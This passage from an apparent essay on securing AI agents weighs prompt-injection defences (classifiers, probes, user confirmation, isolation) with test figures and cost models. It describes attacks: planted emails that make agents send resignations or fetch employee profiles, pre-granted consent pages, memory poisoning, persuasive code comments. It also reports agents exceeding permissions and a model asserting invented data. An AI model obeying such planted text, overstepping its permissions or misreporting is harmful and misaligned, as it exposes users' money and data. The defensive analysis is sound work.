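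Anthropic measured the classifier's errors before releasing auto mode. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its permission. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. An agent usually needs one retry after a false block, but longer tasks tend to have more false blocks. If each of 200 actions has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one is about 55%.

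The browser tests on Claude Opus 5 gave a much better result. With thinking enabled and no safeguards, 3.70% of attack attempts succeeded, with successes in 11 of 129 scenarios. No attempts succeeded with auto mode on. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the success rate from 31.5% to 0.08%. This is the clearest evidence that the safeguards themselves stopped attacks, because Opus 4.8 was so vulnerable without them.

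Anthropic made ten attempts in each of the 129 scenarios, or 1,290 in all. If these were independent samples of the attacks users will meet, zero successes would put the true rate below about 0.23%, with 95% confidence. But ten attempts in the same scenario aren't independent. If only the scenarios count as separate samples, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to ten such attempts.

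Even the looser limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker who knows how auto mode works could find another way past it, as Johann Rehberger did with Claude Code. The zero also measures only whether injections achieved their aim, not how many browsing tasks the agent finished or whether it would have believed a false page.

Probes alone had a smaller effect. Against the adaptive attacker Shade in coding tasks, they reduced its success rate from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% for Claude Mythos 5. When Opus 5 operated a screen without thinking, the rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43%, a difference of one successful attempt.

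A second test in which no attacks succeeded is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models, and none succeeded with auto mode on. But without safeguards, the average success rate for Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Codex's similar reviewer reduced the success rate of attacks on that model from 19.03% to 5.83%.

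Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past both the probe and the classifier, which use different information. Suppose a probe misses 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 6%. If their misses are unrelated, 0.6% of attacks get past both, but up to 6% could if the two tend to miss the same attacks. Both may well miss an instruction that closely resembles the user's own request.

Defences that stop work whenever something looks suspicious can also stop legitimate tasks. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead removes any instructions from the outside text and repeats the agent's latest decision without carrying it out. If the agent no longer chooses the same action, the text probably caused it, and the agent continues from the cleaned version. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and agents completed an average of 76.10% of tasks while under attack. The system raised false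 alarms in 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless cases, and every repeated decision takes extra computing time.

### Asking the user to confirm

A developer can also leave an agent's tools in place and have the agent ask before using the most dangerous ones. OpenAI tested this with tasks in realistic workplace software, such as email, web browsing and sales applications. Ambiguous instructions, similar files and complicated permissions made mistakes likely, though every task could be completed safely. The tests covered unintended actions, not prompt injection.

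OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which specified when the model should stop and get the user's approval. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra had less room to improve, since OpenAI had already trained it to be careful with consequential actions.

For Sol, the biggest improvement was in unauthorised transactions, which fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Data leaks fell less, from 14.1% to 8.8%, and Astra's leak rate barely changed (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). A purchase is an obvious point at which to ask, but a model may paste a confidential figure into a shared document without identifying this as a disclosure, and so not stop to ask.

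The policy is also only text, and a misled model can decide that it already has approval. Atlas did this when a page planted by Zenity gave consent in advance, but the code that blocked the final purchase button still worked. For payments, the firm should build the confirmation step into the payment software instead of relying on the assistant to ask.

The person also has to read the request carefully, and many stop doing so after approving a long series of harmless ones. Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. Anthropic therefore had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

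Only 13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous command, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was making the case for auto mode as its new default. Even so, the decline within sessions is strong evidence of fatigue, and a lack of personal stake doesn't readily explain it.

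Real sessions show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Fatigue could reverse the earlier comparison of two assistants. There, a clerk who caught nine mistakes in ten cut the weaker assistant's average loss to $92 per malicious invoice. If the clerk caught only 13.6%, the average loss would be about $795, well above the $184 for the stronger assistant working alone. A clerk who handles a few payments a day may do much better than testers clicking through dozens of commands, so the firm should measure its own staff's catch rate by sending them test invoices.

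People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were presumably unsatisfactory, but the gap suggests that a firm should ask rarely and make each question worth reading. For the invoice, the payment software could show the old account number beside the new one, with the phone number from the firm's own records. The software should write that message, not the assistant, because a misled assistant might add that it has already phoned the supplier.

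### The designs compared

Researchers have measured the security of these designs much more often than their effect on finished work. The last column of the table therefore gives a measurement of what the user loses where one exists, and a description otherwise.

| Design | Checks that survive | Attacks that remain | Cost in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without a network | Calculations, tests and comparisons of supplied files | False inputs, altered results, leaks through other tools | Jobs that need downloads or live services fail |
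| Stored or approved pages | Public facts on those pages | Planted falsehoods, instructions that cause wrong answers | Recent or unlisted facts are missing |
| Lockdown Mode | Stored pages, uploaded files and any apps still enabled | Wrong answers, leaks through enabled apps or new flaws | No live browsing, deep research or agent mode |
| Separate reader | Reading and extracting facts | False details passed into a correct plan | The planner can't react to what the reader finds |
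| CaMeL | The same, plus rules based on where data came from | False documents, weak policies, handovers between agents | Modest on AgentDojo; fixed-plan designs fell below 12% completion when tools gave false instructions |
| Rule of Two | Depends on which property the developer removes | Misinformation, careless approval | Depends on the property removed |
| Probes and auto mode | All | False facts, attacks that both layers miss | 0.4% of ordinary actions blocked, usually followed by a retry |
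| User confirmation | All, plus anything the person looks up | Requests approved unread, actions the model doesn't ask about | Staff time and interrupted work |

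## Is isolation the safer default?

Each of these designs requires someone to decide which checks a task needs and which attacks the user can tolerate. Often nobody makes that decision, and the agent runs with its default setting. This can happen when a developer connects a model to an application in an afternoon, or when an employee starts using an assistant.

The argument for making isolation that setting has four premises:

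1. Text from outside can redirect an agent.
2. Developers can't reliably prevent this.
3. An isolated agent therefore does less expected harm, meaning the cost of each bad outcome multiplied by its probability and added up.
4. When the risks are uncertain, the more restrictive setting should win.

The third premise needs the most support, because isolation also causes errors. The fourth is a fallback for people who think nobody can determine whether the third is true.

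### Text from outside

There is little doubt that access to outside content exposes an AI system to attack. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack found by OpenAI's automated attacker, which puts a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

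An attack can look like ordinary correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, but it states that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time.

One objection is that the hostile text agents actually meet is much weaker than this. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. The most common template in their full collection was a request for random numbers. Only 13 of 15,387 injections were attempts to extract secrets or a system's private instructions, and many came from site owners who didn't want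 AI systems to copy their content. When the researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing injections, the models complied at most 8% of the time, with the peak among smaller models reading plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

These figures are good evidence about crude attacks, but Khodayari and colleagues found their pages by searching for 3,963 typical phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions. That search could easily miss an email like the one about the restructuring, which worked because it sounded like office business.

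A better objection is that isolated agents read strangers' text too. The accounts assistant has to read the invoice. The first premise therefore justifies keeping out only text that the task doesn't need. Supporters of isolation can fairly reply that this still helps. An agent that reads one invoice reads text from fewer strangers than one that also reads 20 web pages, and a hidden passage can't make an isolated agent fetch more instructions or send anything out.

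### December 2025 and the results since

In December 2025, a government agency and a company that sells agents reached much the same conclusion two weeks apart. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the agency's article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Drawing the contrast with SQL injection described earlier, he argued that a language model has no built-in separation between commands and data, and that training can only approximate one. He called models "inherently confusable" and thought it very possible that nobody would ever fully prevent prompt injection. He wrote that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

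OpenAI then wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes it hard to guarantee that a defense will work every time. This statement carries some weight because it went against OpenAI's interests, as the post was about its own browser. The company also expected to reduce the practical risk substantially by finding attacks before criminals did.

The results since then have been impressive. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic had given an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and better safeguards cut its success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 7.6% to 1.4%. By July 2026, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted this result with OpenAI's admission, but noted that it depends on the added safeguards. In September,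 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, but did not call it immune.

These test results don't refute the December statements, because David C and OpenAI were writing about guarantees, and the tests measure how often particular attacks work. A model can pass 129 scenarios and fail the next one, as the stronger attacker's success rate of about 91% against Opus 5 in coding tests shows.

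Progress has not been steady either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticised Anthropic for reporting such setbacks under a reassuring headline. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its benchmark tests for outcomes that firms fear, including data theft and ransomware.

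So the second premise is true if "reliably prevent" means guaranteeing that nobody can mislead the model, but much less clearly true if it means preventing serious harm. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer lets its workers talk to customers. It assumes that some customers will lie and that some workers will believe them, so its software limits how much a worker can refund.

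The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with ordinary scams misleading. The two differ in at least one important way. A story that fools one employee may not fool the next, but copies of the same model share the same weaknesses. A $50 limit on refunds contains the loss from one gullible worker, but if the same message fools 1,000 copies of an agent, the loss can reach $50,000.

David C also recommends limits that ordinary software enforces, and he passes on a rule from a discussion involving Simon Willison: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An accounts assistant that has opened a stranger's email would have no more power to make payments than the stranger has. This rule would protect the firm's money without isolating the assistant from the public web. Applied strictly, though, it would stop the assistant from opening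 the payment records after reading the invoice, because the stranger has no right to see them. The firm would need another way to check the invoice against its records.

### Acting on unchecked beliefs

Isolation may make an agent more dangerous, because an isolated agent has some false beliefs and often no way to find out which they are. If it can act, it will act on some of them. With access to outside information, it could have tested those beliefs first.

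Isolating an agent from other sources of information doesn't necessarily stop it from acting. Suppose a company asks an agent to clear unused files from a server, and the agent sees a folder called "archive-2019". It reasonably concludes that nobody needs the folder and deletes it. The server's access log would have shown that the payroll program opens the folder every night, but the log wasn't among the files supplied with the task. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the mistake, because no attacker was involved.

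Good evidence shows that capable models can be confident when they shouldn't be. Anthropic used automated summaries to review more than a million of Opus 5's training transcripts and found a surprising number in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. People who tried early versions complained that the model made unsupported claims, sometimes based on invented data, and later retracted them, which helps little if files have already been lost.

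However, the argument works only if someone acts on the false belief. If an isolated agent only drafts a list of folders for an engineer to review, the engineer may catch the mistake. Many isolated agents are like this, because a developer who cuts off the network usually also cuts off most of the ways an agent could do damage. But people act on what agents write. If a clerk pays a fraudster on an assistant's advice, the loss is the same as if the assistant had made the payment.

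The agent must also use its access well. Agents in the shopping experiment described earlier rarely looked for independent evidence about a fake brand they had seen. Early users of Opus 5 reported that it kept rechecking answers it had verified, so a model may check a lot without checking what matters. An internal review also warned Anthropic that the model could pass on claims from agents it directed without verifying them. An agent that could open the access log might still delete the folder without checking the log first.

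Developers can deal with this by building the check into the tool. The deletion software could refuse to remove any folder that another program has opened in the past month, which would prevent the accident even if the agent didn't check. This also supports the case for isolation, because the software could read the log itself and return only a refusal, without passing the check through the model. This works for conditions that a programmer can foresee and write down, such as a changed account number or a recently opened folder. It doesn't work for an open question, such as whether a supplier is still trading, where someone has to find and interpret the evidence.

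### Weighing errors against attacks

The third premise is therefore quantitative. Let *e*₀ be the share of tasks in which an isolated agent makes a harmful error, *e*₁ the share for an agent with access to outside information, and *h* the average harm from such an error. An error counts as harmful only if someone acts on it. Let *x* be the chance that access exposes the agent to an attack during a task, *s* the chance that the attack works, and *d* the damage if it does.

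The expected harm per task is *e*₀*h* for the isolated agent and *e*₁*h* + *xsd* for the agent with access. Access is safer when

(*e*₀ − *e*₁)*h* > *xsd*.

The left side is the harm that checking prevents, and the right side is the harm that attackers add. Dividing both sides by *h* and by *xs* gives the break-even point, the number of times more costly an attack can be than an ordinary error before isolation becomes safer:

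*d*/*h* = (*e*₀ − *e*₁)/(*xs*).

Suppose an isolated agent makes harmful errors in 5% of tasks (*e*₀) and an agent with access makes them in 1% (*e*₁). Suppose also that the agent with access meets attacks in 0.1% of tasks (*x*), and that 4% of those attacks succeed (*s*). These values are illustrative, not measurements. Over 100,000 tasks, access would prevent 4,000 errors and allow four successful attacks. Isolation would be safer only if a successful attack did more than 1,000 times as much harm as an error.

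The table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Errors prevented per 100,000 tasks | Successful attacks per 100,000 tasks | Break-even *d*/*h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 4 | 1,000 |
| An attack in 1% of tasks | 4,000 | 40 | 100 |
| An attack in every task | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1 |
| Attacks work 0.2% of the time | 4,000 | 0.2 | 20,000 |
| Attacks work 90% of the time | 4,000 | 90 | 44 |
| Access prevents an error in only 0.5% of tasks | 500 | 4 | 125 |
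| Access prevents no errors | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If every task brings an attack, break-even falls to one, meaning isolation is safer whenever an attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. An attack nearly always will if the agent can move money or read secrets, because an attacker chooses the most profitable mistake, while ordinary errors are at worst random. If access prevents no errors, isolation is safer whenever there is any risk of attack.

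The 4% success rate is somewhat high for the best current models facing a single prepared attack. Anthropic reports that single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the July Gray Swan benchmark. But 4% is far too low for an attacker who can practise on the same system. The reduction in errors is just as hard to estimate. In earlier comparisons of the same model with and without search, the results with search ranged from much better to slightly worse. Those comparisons also counted wrong answers, most of which would have harmed nobody.

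Attacks that arrive in material the task supplies threaten an agent with or without access, so *x* should include only the additional attacks that access makes possible. Access may even make an attack hidden in an invoice less likely to succeed, if the assistant checks the invoice against a reliable record.

An isolated agent can also abstain. If it declined the 4,000 tasks that it would get right only with access, its rate of harmful errors would fall to 1%, and access would no longer prevent any harm by this measure. But those tasks would remain undone, probably along with others that the agent would have got right without access. Declining a trivia question does almost no harm, but a user who is refused an answer about whether two medicines are safe together may ask a pharmacist or may guess. An abstaining agent can be safer even if nobody wants to use it, but the benefit is lost if the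 developer replaces it with an agent that guesses.

### What averages hide

Attackers don't choose their targets at random, and the agents that attract attacks are also the ones that can do the most damage. Suppose that 1% of agents can make large payments and that all attacks are aimed at them. The average chance of meeting an attack is still 0.1% per task, but it is 10% for those agents and zero for the rest. If a successful attack does 1,000*h* of harm on the agents that can pay and only *h* on the others, the average harm across all agents is about 11*h*. Multiplying the averages gives an expected harm of about 0.00044*h* per task, far below the 0.04*h* that checking saves. The true figure is 0.04*h*, about 91 times as high, because the attacks all fall on the agents where they do the most harm.

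In this example the overall harm and benefit are equal, yet almost no agent is near the break-even point. Access is clearly safer for the 99% of agents that can't make payments, but for the 1% that can, attacks cause 4*h* of harm per task, 100 times what checking prevents. Any single default would therefore be wrong for one of the two groups.

One payload can also reach many agents at once. Anthropic warns of this for text planted on a public page or in a shared document. Suppose 100,000 agents each do one task a day. If attacks are spread evenly, the starting values give about four successes a day. If the agents instead all read the same popular page, and that page carries an attack on one day in 1,000, there are about 4,000 successes on that day and none on the others. The average is still four a day, but a bank that could absorb four successes every day might not survive 4,000 in one day.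 Even 4,000 may be too low, because copies of one model given similar tasks will tend to fall for the same wording.

Harm can also occur long after an attack. Some assistants store notes from one conversation to use in later ones. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* explains that an attacker can plant a false fact in these notes once, and the assistant may act on it weeks later in a conversation unrelated to the attacker. The security specialists interviewed for the article say that mostly researchers have demonstrated this so far. If an assistant uses the false fact in 50 later tasks, all 50 belong in *d*, even though a log of those tasks would show no contact with an attacker.

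The least certain number is *x*. If eight pages in a million contain an injection, an agent reading 20 random pages would meet one in about 0.016% of tasks. The SmarterArticles blog post *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security company Check Point in which detections of indirect prompt injection approached 1% of all observed prompts, roughly 60 times that rate, after rising about fivefold between March and May 2026. The web scan counted pages, including many with harmless injections, while Check Point's figure covers traffic that its systems observed and may include false alarms. Neither figure estimates how often a particular firm's agent will meet a serious attack.

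A firm can work around some of this ignorance by calculating how common attacks would have to be before isolation became safer. With the starting values for errors and attack success, and an attack that does ten times as much harm as an error, the threshold is 10% of tasks. Few agents are likely to be attacked that often. If an attack does 1,000 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and no published figure is good enough for a firm to judge whether its own attack rate is above or below that.

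The choice of default may change how common attacks are. David C recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had protected themselves. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course. If developers give agents broad access while attacks are rare, they also give criminals a reason to write more of them. Today's low attack rates are therefore a better reason to give today's agents access than to make access the lasting rule.

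### Fail-safe defaults

The fourth premise becomes important when the numbers are this uncertain. Its best support is fail-safe defaults, an old rule of computer security. The rule is one of eight design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (excerpted for a university course in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). Under this rule, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, a program has no access to anything unless someone has identified a reason to grant it. Designers of a large system will overlook some files, and the rule keeps those files closed.

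Saltzer and Schroeder defended the rule by comparing the effects of design mistakes. If a system grants access by explicit permission, a mistake usually leads to a refusal, which they considered safe "since it will be quickly detected". Someone who can't open a file they need will complain. A mistake in a system that lists what to forbid usually lets someone in, and this may never be noticed in normal use because people with too much access have no reason to complain.

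This reasoning applies well to payments. If the bank's software wrongly refuses a transfer, the clerk finds out by the time the supplier asks for the money, but if it wrongly allows one, the firm may not notice until the money has gone. The reasoning also applies to agents that can delete files, publish code or send email.

Denying information is different, because the refusal may leave no trace. An assistant without access to the payment records still produces a recommendation, which looks normal but lacks the one fact that would have changed it. As the tests of guessing and broken search tools showed, a model may not mention what is missing. The clerk then has no more reason to complain than a person with too much access does. Saltzer and Schroeder called a refusal safe because people would notice it quickly, and that reason doesn't hold when the missing information matters most.

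What counts as *fail-safe* also depends on which failure someone has in mind. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the rule with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and people inside may use only in an emergency. The door is locked from the outside to keep thieves out, but it has to open from the inside so people can escape a fire. Locking it on both sides would stop more thefts, but it wouldn't make the door safer, because people could be trapped in a fire.

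Supporters of isolation can answer that developers should make missing information as visible as a refused permission. One way is to leave the search tool in the agent's list but have it return an explicit refusal. The refusal signals to the model that a check was unavailable, the application can show this to the user, and the developer gets a log of refused requests that shows which tasks need more access. This would restore much of the original argument, but it works only if the agent tries to look something up. If the agent accepts a supplier's new account number without trying to check it, no refusal will be shown or logged.

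Access can also fail silently. A stolen list of suppliers looks the same to its owner after the theft, and an attacker can tell the agent not to mention his instructions in its reply. Silent failures therefore undermine the claim that isolation is automatically safer when nobody knows the risks, but they aren't a reason to prefer access.

Least privilege, another of the eight principles, gives clearer guidance: every program should have only the privileges it needs to complete its job. Those privileges depend on the job, so the principle can support granting access as well as removing it, though it is often read only as a reason to remove it. A program whose job is to pay genuine invoices and not forged ones needs to read the supplier's old account number. It doesn't need to browse the whole web or read the human resources files.

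Another reason for caution under uncertainty is that some harms can't be reversed. A firm can correct a wrong answer once someone notices it, but it can't make a stolen password secret again. This is a good reason to treat irreversible outcomes more strictly than their average harm suggests, whether or not an attack causes them. If an isolated agent deletes the payroll folder, for example, that may also be impossible to undo. The argument supports refusing irreversible actions by default, including the disclosure of private data, until someone grants permission. It gives no general reason to deny an agent the information that would show whether an action is a mistake.

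### Three agents

A public question-answering system has no private data and can only reply. An attacker can only make its answer wrong, so an attack may do about as much harm as an ordinary error. With *d* = *h* and the starting error rates, access is safer unless attacks reach every question, so search is the better default.

Isolation can be safer on subjects where planted pages are both common and persuasive. If false pages mislead the model half the time, access remains safer only while fewer than 8% of questions lead to them. If the attacker's falsehood does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, as a fake cure might, the limit falls to 0.8%. For medical questions, a developer could restrict search to vetted sites, which should remove many false pages. It should also remove most of the known injections, because Khodayari and colleagues found injections on only 285 of the 24.8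 million hosts in their main web sample, and site operators themselves had written about 81% of those injections.

Each kind of access the invoice agent might have needs a separate decision. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is a fraud for $18,400, and an isolated assistant spots a fifth of the frauds from the text alone. As before, a $20 phone call to the supplier's old number exposes any fraud. Suppose also that 2% of invoices, including all the fraudulent ones, give a new account number. The average cost per invoice is then as follows.

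| Arrangement | Fraud losses | Phone calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated assistant pays without a call | $14.72 | $0 | $14.72 |
| Isolated assistant, clerk phones about every invoice | $0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Assistant compares accounts with the payment records, clerk phones about new ones | $0 | $0.40 | $0.40 |

An isolated assistant can't tell which account numbers are new, and a fraudster can change one without mentioning it. The firm must then either accept the fraud or pay for a call about every invoice, which costs more than the fraud. Access to the records makes calling affordable because the assistant can identify which invoices need a call. Even if hidden instructions made the assistant skip the comparison in 4% of frauds, this would add only about 74 cents to the average cost per invoice. The firm can avoid most of that cost by having the payment software compare the numbers,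 and the model then doesn't need to see the records.

Giving the same assistant open web access is a poor bargain. It could save the firm at most the remaining 40 cents, and probably much less, because suppliers rarely publish their account numbers. If the assistant can also read the payment records, a thief could trick it into sending the supplier list. At the starting values for *x* and *s*, a theft that cost the firm $250,000 would add an average of $10 to the cost of each invoice. The best default is therefore to let the assistant read the payment records but not the open web, and to prevent it from paying a new account until a person has phoned.

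An offline code reviewer reads a company's private code, runs the tests and reports likely bugs. The tests run on the same machine and already provide strong checks, so network access prevents fewer errors. If access prevented a harmful error in 0.5% of reviews, isolation would be safer once a successful attack cost more than 125 times as much as a missed bug. For a missed bug that costs $200 on average, that threshold is $25,000, and a thief with the company's source code and any passwords left in it could easily do more damage than that. An agent's own overreach is a separate reason to limit its network access. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

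Isolation suits this reviewer as long as its tests and supplied documents cover what it needs to know. They won't cover a security flaw discovered last week in a package the code uses, but the company can give the reviewer a fresh copy of a public list of known flaws each morning to search offline. The company should also prevent the reviewer from merging code on its own, because a stranger who submits a change can include a comment that persuades the reviewer to approve it. Cutting off the network doesn't prevent this, since the comment is in the file under review.
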